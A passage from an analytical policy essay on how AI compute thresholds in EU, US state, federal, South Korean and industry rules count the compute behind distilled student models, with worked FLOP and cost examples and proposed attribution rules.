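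Designation matters more for distillation, because excluding teacher training leaves most students below the compute threshold. Under Article 51(1), a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models poses systemic risk whatever its compute. In practice, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, a provider has to report a model only if it meets the compute threshold or falls under the rule on large modifications. The Commission has to find other models itself or act on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It then uses criteria in an annex to the Act to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

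This correction may come months after a model reaches the market, because the duties for a model designated for its capabilities start once the Commission has informed the provider. For a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they start as soon as it meets the threshold, which can be during training. The provider of a designated model can't ask for a reassessment until six months after the designation, and it must give new reasons.

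Together, these rules make excluding the teacher's training compute more defensible than it looks in the annex alone. The EU accepts that measuring compute will miss some capable students, and it relies on the Commission to identify them.

### The rules in December 2026

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law under powers the law grants. It can revise or withdraw the guidelines whenever it considers this necessary, and the list of excluded compute may change as technology develops.

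Pressure to revise the threshold began soon after the guidelines came out. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. In February 2026 the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on press reports of an internal note. The criteria for systemic risk, which could bring capable student models with little compute of their own under the systemic-risk rules, had lower priority in the same note.

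Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it. If the threshold were raised, generation compute would be less likely to decide a student's status, because a student would need far more of it to reach the threshold. The rules for what counts would stay the same.

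The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), but the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The scientific panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

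Providers still report their own compute figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, that calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of compute. For a student model, that would mean checking how much text a teacher generated and how much of it the developer threw away.

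## What American laws, other countries and industry guidance count

American laws give much less detail about what to count than the European Commission's guidelines. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions only the compute used to train and modify the model itself. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered some student models because of the teacher they learned from, without counting the teacher's compute. The legislature removed that clause in 2026.

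### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, defined two kinds of "frontier model" in its first print. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was any model that a developer produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, whatever the distilled model cost.

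The final version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed covered a distilled model only if its compute cost more than $5 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make the following year.

A clause like this works by descent. No FLOP move from the teacher to the student, and the student's own total never has to reach 10^26. Under the version Hochul signed, a student was a frontier model if it met four conditions:

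- its teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train;
- its developer had used that larger model, or its output, to train the student by a "supervised learning technique";
- the student had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher;
- the student's final training run cost more than $5 million at average published cloud prices.

The clause covered only one generation of student models, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training. It did not cover a model distilled only from a covered student, even if most of what that model learned came indirectly from the original teacher.

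The definition of distillation included both generated text and soft labels, and it set no minimum share of teacher data. A student could therefore qualify even if its teacher wrote only 1% of its training tokens. But the definition excluded any student as large as its teacher, and it didn't specify whether to compare mixture-of-experts models by total or active parameters. It is also unclear whether "supervised" learning includes on-policy distillation, since the student writes the training text.

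The capability condition would have been the hardest to apply in advance. Before training, a developer can find out whether the teacher qualifies and roughly what the student will cost, but it can't be sure how closely the student's capabilities will match the teacher's.

The teacher in the running example needs a bigger training run to test the clause. If the same 400-billion-parameter teacher trained on 75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its training compute would rise to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, that would cost about $126 million, so the teacher would be a frontier model.

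The 8-billion-parameter student costs about $340,000 to train, so the clause wouldn't cover it however capable it was. A student with 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $5.9 million, so the clause would cover it if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's.

Counting only the final training run creates a loophole. If the teacher writes its text beforehand, the cost of generating it is not part of the student's final run. If the teacher instead runs alongside the small student and supplies soft labels for all 10 trillion tokens, its 8 × 10^24 FLOP arguably belong to that run. The cost then rises from $340,000 to $5.9 million, above the minimum. The developer could bring the cost back down by computing and storing the soft labels beforehand, if it had enough storage, and the student would end up with the same parameters.

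Both dollar conditions also depend on the price of compute. At the price above, training a teacher with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost only $84 million, so neither the teacher nor any of its students would be covered. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause review of the bill, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, pointed out that this gap would grow as hardware became cheaper.

### Would the clause have caught start-ups?

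In *New York's RAISE Act*, a law-firm briefing, John Eden imagined a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. Eden argued that the act would require the start-up to have written safety protocols, annual reviews, five years of record-keeping and a system for reporting incidents, all designed for much larger companies.

The text of the Act doesn't support this. Even if the start-up's student were a frontier model, the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A company with $30 million couldn't have spent that much. Eden's briefing also describes large developers as companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the amendment that added that test also removed the distillation clause. The start-up would be far too small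 to meet that test as well.

Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, made the same point about the $100 million condition. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that none of the 9,000 New York start-ups that opponents claimed to be defending would have to do anything.

The opponents had a better argument about how spending accumulates. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* objected that the $100 million wasn't limited to a single period. The Act set no time limit, so a company that only distilled other companies' models could eventually become a large developer. But only spending on the final training runs of frontier models counted. The company would have to train about twenty students at just over $5 million each to reach $100 million, and it would hardly be a small start-up by then.

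A start-up could also have become a large developer without spending $100 million on training, by buying a covered student model outright. When a developer transferred all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient took over the developer's legal responsibilities. Buying only text generated by the teacher would not have made the start-up a large developer.

The AI Alliance, which spoke for the open-source community, raised a different concern, that start-ups would lose access to the open models they build on, partly because of obligations on AI derived from frontier models. The $100 million condition doesn't address this concern, because it doesn't protect a large company that publishes a teacher. That company's testing procedure had to address whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This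 requirement might have discouraged some developers from publishing their models, though it also applied to closed models.

In practice, the clause would mainly have affected students made by companies that were already large developers, and the change between the two prints mattered most for them. In the March 2025 print, the $5 million figure was part of the test for a large developer, so every qualifying student of such a developer was a frontier model, even one that cost $340,000. The final print moved the figure into the definition of a distilled frontier model, which exempted cheap students regardless of who trained them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the March wording as the original law's test for large developers, which may explain some of the confusion about whom the figure affected.

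Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many models would have met all the conditions. Its answer was probably none in mid-2025, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It also estimated that about six companies besides the frontier developers would spend more than $5 million on a distilled model by 2029. These are a chatbot's guesses, and no developer had to publish the figures needed to check them.

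### What California's definition leaves open

The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repealed the whole RAISE Act article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. On its face, the earlier version took effect 90 days after signing, so its distillation clause was in force for about a week.

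The amendment also removed the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million. The legislature's findings don't mention distillation or explain why the clause was removed. Cooley attributes most of the changes to alignment with California's law, which had no such clause.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The counted compute "shall include computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's law now uses the same wording.

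The definition clearly covers the student's own training compute. It doesn't mention generation compute or teacher training compute, but because it uses the word "include", one could argue that other compute counts too.

Whether generation compute counts may depend on how the student learns. When a teacher runs alongside the student to supply soft labels, its forward passes are plausibly "computing for the original training run". The argument for counting them is weaker when the teacher generated the text months earlier, because producing training data is not training. The question will rarely matter at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since the example teacher would have to generate about 124 trillion tokens to bring the small student's total that high.

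Teacher training compute would matter much more, since the example teacher exceeds 10^26 FLOP by itself. Distillation into fresh parameters doesn't modify the teacher, though a lawyer might argue that it is a "material modification" of a "preceding foundation model" and that the teacher's original training run therefore counts. New York's legislature also deleted a clause about distilled models, which is another reason not to read one back into the compute definition.

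The argument is stronger for a pruned student, which keeps some of the teacher's weights. If pruning is a material modification, the teacher's original run counts in full and the student is a frontier model. The table compares the two approaches for students of the 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP teacher, assuming each student is similar enough to the teacher to meet New York's capability condition.

| Student | Cost of final training run | Frontier model under the 2025 RAISE Act? | Frontier model under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act? |
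|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's text | $340,000 | No | No |
| 8 billion parameters, with the teacher running alongside for every token | $5.9 million, if the teacher's compute counts | Arguably | No |
| 70 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's text | $5.9 million | Yes | No |
| 8 billion parameters, pruned from the teacher and trained further | $340,000 | No | Probably |

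New York's repealed clause and California's definition therefore apply to different students. New York's clause could cover an expensive student that shared no weights with its teacher, but not a cheap pruned one. California's definition depends on shared weights, so it can cover the pruned student but not the one that shares no weights.

No one has duties for a frontier model unless it has a "frontier developer," so the open questions matter less than they otherwise would. A frontier developer is a person who trained the model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A start-up that buys text generated by a teacher model hasn't used the compute that trained the teacher. On a literal reading, it wouldn't become a frontier developer even if a court counted that compute toward its student model.

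The same reading would exempt a start-up that used little compute of its own to prune or fine-tune another company's open model. But Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. They have some reason to check, because the definition of counted compute includes the original training run without specifying who must have paid for it.

If one company trains both models, the teacher already makes that company a frontier developer. If the student is also a frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the student. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments in the report. If the student isn't a frontier model, the company can release it without the report or the summaries, even if it distilled the student from a model it had assessed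 as dangerous.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that some duties now apply to frontier developers regardless of revenue. The amendment thus removed distilled models from the act but extended basic reporting to companies that had spent less than $100 million.

Both states can revisit these definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a narrow count, because a student's developer may not know how much compute went into training a closed teacher. But the California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks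 and require further legislation.

New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could use these powers to clarify whether a teacher's forward passes count, or to ask large developers which teachers they used. Restoring coverage of models based on their descent from other models would probably require legislation, since it would add a new kind of frontier model to the statute.

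### Federal rules, past and proposed, and South Korea

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, the order inspired the thresholds in later American bills. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order didn't mention distillation or list which operations to count.

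Epoch AI interprets the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute and leaving out synthetic data generation. That is the most natural reading of "trained using", but the order did not explicitly exclude generation compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, issued that month, used the figure for a different purpose. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models. This control didn't directly address distillation, because a foreign company that trained its own student on a teacher's text wouldn't have received the teacher's weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

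The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would give the Department of Energy broad access to advanced models. Developers would have to supply code, weights and training data on request or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could then examine how much of the training data came from a teacher. They wouldn't necessarily learn how much of the teacher's text the developer had thrown away, and producing that text takes most of the generation compute in the running example.

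*The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House bill from 2026, would introduce federal oversight of frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill, which would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, says that any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Heavier duties would begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the heaviest at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

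Money spent on text generated by a teacher model might help move a company into a higher tier, depending on what counts as AI development. But if the bill counts only a model's own training toward the 10^26 operations, a start-up that trains the example student would still fall outside the basic category, as it does in California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose "cumulative" training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. In the EU's AI Act, "cumulative" compute includes synthetic data generation. The Korean Act itself doesn't define the word or mention distillation, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether a teacher's forward passes count. As in California, counting the teacher's own training would make a bigger difference than counting its forward passes.

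### Industry conventions

Developers and researchers had their own conventions for counting compute before most of these laws existed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, set out principles in *Issue Brief: Measuring Training Compute*, which Casper and colleagues date to 2024. Like the European Commission's guidelines, the brief recommends counting every operation equally and leaving out repeated calculations that only save memory. It also excludes discarded versions or branches of a model, and allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

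The brief doesn't mention teachers, distillation or synthetic data, and its principles support different answers on whether to count a teacher's compute. It excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That reason doesn't apply to a teacher, whose outputs do put information into the student. But the brief also treats models as separate unless the developer has at least partly trained them together. In its example, developers shouldn't combine the compute of a chat model and a separate safety filter. A frozen teacher is also separate from its student by this test.

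The second principle seems to fit this case better because it concerns the boundary between models. It would exclude the teacher's training, but it doesn't determine whether the operations a teacher performs for a particular student count as part of that student's training.

The Forum has since warned, in *Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that malicious actors could use distillation to copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Counting only the student's own training compute would give little sign of such copying.

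The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models. For each model, the group adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them and excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* specifies that the total includes the training of any "pretrained base models used as components". The total for a pruned student of the example teacher would therefore include the teacher's full 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while a student trained on the teacher's text would be counted at only its own 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

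Epoch AI's database has a field for the base model that a developer fine-tuned, filled in for 709 models, but no field for a teacher model. Anyone who wanted to recalculate compute totals under a different attribution rule would have to look for teachers in the notes or the original papers.

Leaving out generation compute often changes an estimate by less than the estimate's own uncertainty. Epoch AI's most reliable category, "confident", allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. Adding generation compute would multiply the example student's total by 2.7, which is within that range. Adding the teacher's training compute would multiply it by more than 370, which exceeds the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its most speculative estimates.

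Some entries may include a teacher's contribution by accident. When a developer publishes too little about a model's size or data, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. A distilled student scores better than its own training compute would predict, so this method would tend to overestimate that compute. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates when studying how compute relates to benchmark performance, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

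## Counting the teacher's whole training run

Under full inheritance, a student's total includes all of its teacher's training compute. No law or guideline described so far applies this rule to a student that starts from fresh parameters, and the European Commission expressly excludes a parent model's training. Casper and colleagues come close to recommending full inheritance, since they would count a teacher's compute unless the teacher was openly available.

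In its complete form, the rule reaches back through every generation of teachers:

Total(S) = Own(S) + Gen(S) + Σ [Own(A) + Gen(A)]

S is the student, Own is a model's own training compute, and Gen is the compute its teachers used to generate data for it. The sum runs over the student's ancestors A (its teachers, their teachers and so on), counting each once. For the example student, which has one teacher, this gives about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

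### The argument for full inheritance

The argument for counting the teacher's whole training run is that laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and a student gets part of its capability from its teacher. If both premises are true, a total that leaves out the teacher's compute makes the student look less capable than it is.

Epoch AI argues that a teacher's compute largely determines what its student can learn. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Counting the teacher's whole training run would make DistilBERT's total slightly higher than its teacher's, which is a much better guide to its capabilities than the 3 percent.

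*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how distillation can keep a model below a threshold that ordinary training to the same capability level would have crossed. If the developer never releases the teacher, the public benefits from the larger training run only through the student.

The premise that compute tracks capability is weaker here than it is for ordinary training. Researchers established the correlation using models whose compute went into their own parameters, so an operation used to train a teacher may not do as much for the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation performed worse than ordinary training once the total included the teacher's compute, which suggests that the teacher's operations do less. A full-inheritance total is therefore closer to an upper limit on a student's capability than to an estimate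 of it.

### DeepSeek's comparison

The best-known evidence that capability comes from the teacher is an experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used two methods to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, to reason.

One version of the model learned by reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces successful attempts at problems. It worked on mathematics, coding and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. The other version had no reinforcement learning and trained on two or three passes through about 800,000 written responses, most of them from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. About 600,000 of these were solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek had sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

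The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 contains easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The two smaller students started from different base models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
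|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on every test than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably used less compute, not counting the teacher's. The responses it was trained on averaged about 5,400 tokens, so two or three passes over them took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the attempts in the reinforcement learning run were about as long, generating them and training on them took at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

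This is good evidence that R1's outputs contained something the smaller model couldn't learn by itself in a run of that size, but it is weaker evidence about R1's compute. DeepSeek didn't train a third version on solutions from a much smaller teacher, so the experiment can't separate the value of R1's long training from the value of having 600,000 checked solutions.

A second study supports the same conclusion. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with its base model and with a version of the base model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve given enough attempts. The distilled model could solve problems the base model could not solve even with many attempts, apparently because it had learned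 new ways of reasoning from R1.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes distillation as separating the discovery of reasoning, which takes a great deal of compute, from its application, which doesn't. Supporters of full inheritance can fairly say that someone had to supply the compute for the discovery.

The count should also depend on which version of the teacher generated the data. By DeepSeek's account, much of the reasoning data came from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of R1, which DeepSeek then trained further. Compute spent after the checkpoint can't have affected that data, so using the finished model's total would overcount the compute behind it.

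### How much of the teacher gets across

Full inheritance adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's. This works well only if teachers trained with similar amounts of compute benefit their students about equally, so it isn't enough to show that some of a student's capability comes from its teacher. Recent experiments mostly contradict the assumption of equal benefit.

Student size makes a large difference to performance but can barely change the full-inheritance total. Suppose the example teacher taught two students with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 10 trillion tokens. Their full-inheritance totals would be 3.7 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 percent apart. R1's students of those sizes scored 28.9 and 72.6 on AIME.

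The benefit of having a teacher can shrink as the student gets larger. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), training students to match a teacher's output probabilities raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics by 4.3 points and a 1.7-billion-parameter model's by 2.6. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost a point. The larger students still had problems to learn from, since the 4-billion-parameter model was failing about half of them.

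Transfer also varies by task, even with the same teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by three commercial models. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone. On MATH, a harder set, the teachers' reasoning brought the score to between 12 and 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for questions and answers alone.

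In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student that practised on English mathematics problems also improved on Chinese ones and on longer ones, but its gains carried over unevenly to other subjects. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter student on 44 tasks unlike those it had trained on. The teacher completed 20, and the student completed 9 in one run and 11 in another.

A teacher trained with more compute often produces better students, but not reliably. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on five reasoning tasks. The larger teacher produced better or comparable students on four tasks, but the smaller one was better for small students on the fifth. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters could improve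 a student's predictions on unfamiliar text, although it slightly worsened them on text like the training data.

The developer's choices also affect the student's performance. *Interaction Scaling* tried four training recipes on the same 37 examples from one teacher, varying how much reasoning the student saw. The student's success rate on 18 hard tasks ranged from 6 to 44 percent. The test was small, but the teacher's compute was the same for all four recipes.

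*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which researchers adjusted teachers to keep their own performance but ruin any student that learned from them. One such teacher, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83 percent on a test of common sense, and its student scored 6.5 percent. The researchers could also adjust a teacher so that its students did better than usual. Full inheritance would give the ruined student and the improved one almost the same compute total.

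### Objections and replies

Full inheritance counts the same training run many times. If the example teacher has 100 students, its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP appear in 101 totals. This doesn't make a capability filter's arithmetic wrong, but it puts many more models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each had ten students, between 1,133 and 3,366 models would be above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would prefer a threshold that captures only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can thoroughly examine only a limited number.

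One option is to assess a teacher and its students together. Casper and colleagues mention regulating "model families" as a way to avoid repeating the same requirements for very similar models. This could work well when one company makes the whole family, but it would be much harder when the students belong to other companies, which may not know of each other.

Full inheritance would also give a tiny or narrow student a frontier-sized total. Suppose a university group has the example teacher label a billion tokens of medical abstracts, then uses them to train a 100-million-parameter model that sorts abstracts by topic. The group's own training takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but the total with full inheritance is 3.6 × 10^25, sixty million times as much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing academics, small companies and individual researchers as an advantage of thresholds,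 and full inheritance would largely remove that advantage.

A regulator could exempt models without general abilities, as the EU does in effect by presuming systemic risk only for general-purpose models. This would exempt the medical classifier but not the 8-billion-parameter example student, which is general enough to be covered. Its provider, like those of most other small students, would have to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. The regulator would then be judging models by their capabilities, and the compute figure would have saved it little work.

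The third objection is that a chain of teachers has no natural stopping point. R1, for example, first learned from the outputs of an earlier model, R1-Zero. This matters less if models keep getting larger. Suppose each teacher took a quarter as much compute to train as the model it taught. Even an endless chain would then add only a third of the last model's own compute (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...).

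The problem is real when large models teach smaller ones. The example teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would count in full toward its student's student and every later generation, however little of the teacher's knowledge remained. Almost every new model might eventually have a frontier ancestor, because the web contains so much model-written text. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model produced it.

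Methods for tracing a student's teacher work best when the teacher is already familiar. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tried to identify teachers from their students' outputs. Its method was right 83 percent of the time for unseen students, but only 61 percent of the time for unseen teachers. These were direct teachers, and a teacher's teacher would presumably be harder to identify.

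### Narrower versions of the rule

Three changes to full inheritance would answer some of these objections. A regulator could add only the largest ancestor's compute instead of the sum of all ancestors' compute, require a minimum amount of distillation before a student inherits any compute, or stop inheritance after one generation.

The table applies each version to three students. All have 8 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, 1 percent of which come from teachers. The developer keeps a tenth of the text the teachers write. The first is the example student. The second, a "grandstudent", learns from the example student instead of the original teacher. The third learns from five specialist teachers, each with 100 billion parameters and trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Every version counts the compute used to generate teacher text for the student itself.

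| Version | Example student | Grandstudent | Student of five specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ancestors | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Largest ancestor only | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Only if teachers wrote at least 10% of the tokens | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| One generation only | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

Counting only the largest ancestor makes sense when several teachers have largely overlapping capabilities. In an early speech-recognition experiment described in *Knowledge distillation*, an online course chapter, combining ten models raised accuracy from 58.9 to 61.1 percent, and a single student of all ten reached 60.8 percent. Summing the ten training runs would greatly overstate a gain of about two points. But this rule would also let a developer lower the counted compute by splitting one large teacher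 into specialists. In the table, using five specialists brings the student just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Requiring a minimum amount of distillation would keep a model from being assigned a frontier model's total training compute because of a few stray web pages containing that model's output. The threshold is hard to set because small amounts of teacher data can have large effects. R1's 800,000 responses came to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would be less than half a percent of the training data even for a base model trained on only one trillion tokens.

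Measuring the minimum in compute wouldn't help much. Pistillo and Villalobos would count ordinary fine-tuning under American rules only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and distillation from R1 added about 1 percent of that. A similar minimum for distillation would therefore have excluded DeepSeek's student, which is the case that makes full inheritance attractive.

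Counting only one generation of teachers, as New York's repealed distillation clause did, makes the rule much easier to apply, because a developer usually knows which model it used as a teacher even if it doesn't know how that model was trained. But it also makes the rule easy to avoid. In the table, putting one small model between the original teacher and the final student cuts the one-generation total from 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra step might make the final student less capable, but the rule doesn't take the size of that loss into account.

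Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that, rather than apply full inheritance, regulators allow for the possibility that reusing a model, including by distillation, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. If that means multiplying the example student's own training compute by ten, the result is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold and far below the full-inheritance total. They caution that estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

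### Why do reused weights carry their compute?

Regulators already accept a form of full inheritance when a developer reuses weights. On the most natural reading of the European guidelines, a student pruned from the example teacher has a total of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while one trained on the teacher's private text has 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the two might perform equally well. If earlier compute counts because it makes the later model more capable, the same reason seems to apply when a student learns from the teacher's text instead of reusing its weights.

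Erben and colleagues would count computation only if it directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. If a teacher is frozen, they would count only its forward passes. If two models train together and each learns from the other's current state, they would count the training of both. This gives developers a fairly clear test, but it doesn't explain why knowledge that reaches the final model indirectly should matter less.

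They also argue that producing synthetic data is closer to making a dataset than to training a model, because a developer can store the data and later train entirely different models on it. But weights are reusable too. Many developers can start from the same open base model, and its compute still counts toward each of their totals.

A better reason is that copying weights transfers more of a model's ability than distillation does. An exact copy can do everything the original can before any further training, whereas a student with fresh parameters starts with none of those abilities, and what it learns depends on its size, data and training recipe. This justifies treating an intact copy differently from a distilled student. It is less convincing for a pruned student, which in the example keeps only 2 percent of the teacher's parameters and has to relearn much of what it lost by imitating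 the teacher.

Even when a developer merges the weights of several models into one, Erben and colleagues would count any shared base model only once, then add the compute spent on specializing each version. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a developer trained two versions of it further, with 8 × 10^23 FLOP each, before merging them. Adding the two versions' totals would give 1.76 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting the base once gives 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

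Their maximum-compute rule for a mixture of experts built from existing models counts only the largest component, because they think the combination mostly draws on abilities its components already had. They have seen no evidence that developers commonly use such combinations to hide compute, and would reconsider the rule if that changed.

The same reasoning applies to distillation, since a student also draws heavily on abilities its teacher already had. Treating distilled knowledge like reused weights would therefore support the largest-ancestor version of the rule better than the full sum. But even that version puts every student's total above the compute used to train its largest ancestor. This would be reasonable if distillation passed on nearly everything that copying does, but it can pass on much less. R1's smallest student scored 28.9 on AIME, compared with 79.8 for its teacher.

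## Counting only the compute spent generating the data

A regulator that finds full inheritance too broad can count the work a teacher does for a student and leave out the work of making the teacher. Under this generation-only rule, the student's total is

Total(S) = Own(S) + Gen(S)

For the example student, this gives 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10^25 if the teacher's training counts too.

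The argument for counting only generation compute is that nobody would have generated the data without the student, but the teacher would still exist. Totals can also be added across models without double-counting, as long as no two students share a dataset, because a teacher's training compute counts only toward the teacher and each student's total includes only work done for that student.

The causal argument fails when a developer trains a teacher for a single student and never uses it again. How much compute the rule leaves out in that case depends on the sizes of the student and the budget. Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a compute budget among training the teacher, running it, and training the student. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a budget of 10^25 FLOP or more, most of the compute should be split equally between training the student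 and running the teacher, so the generation-only total is close to the full total. For a student above about 10 billion parameters, a third of a budget that large should go to training the teacher. With a small student and a budget of 10^21 FLOP or less, most of the compute should go to training the teacher, which the rule would leave out.

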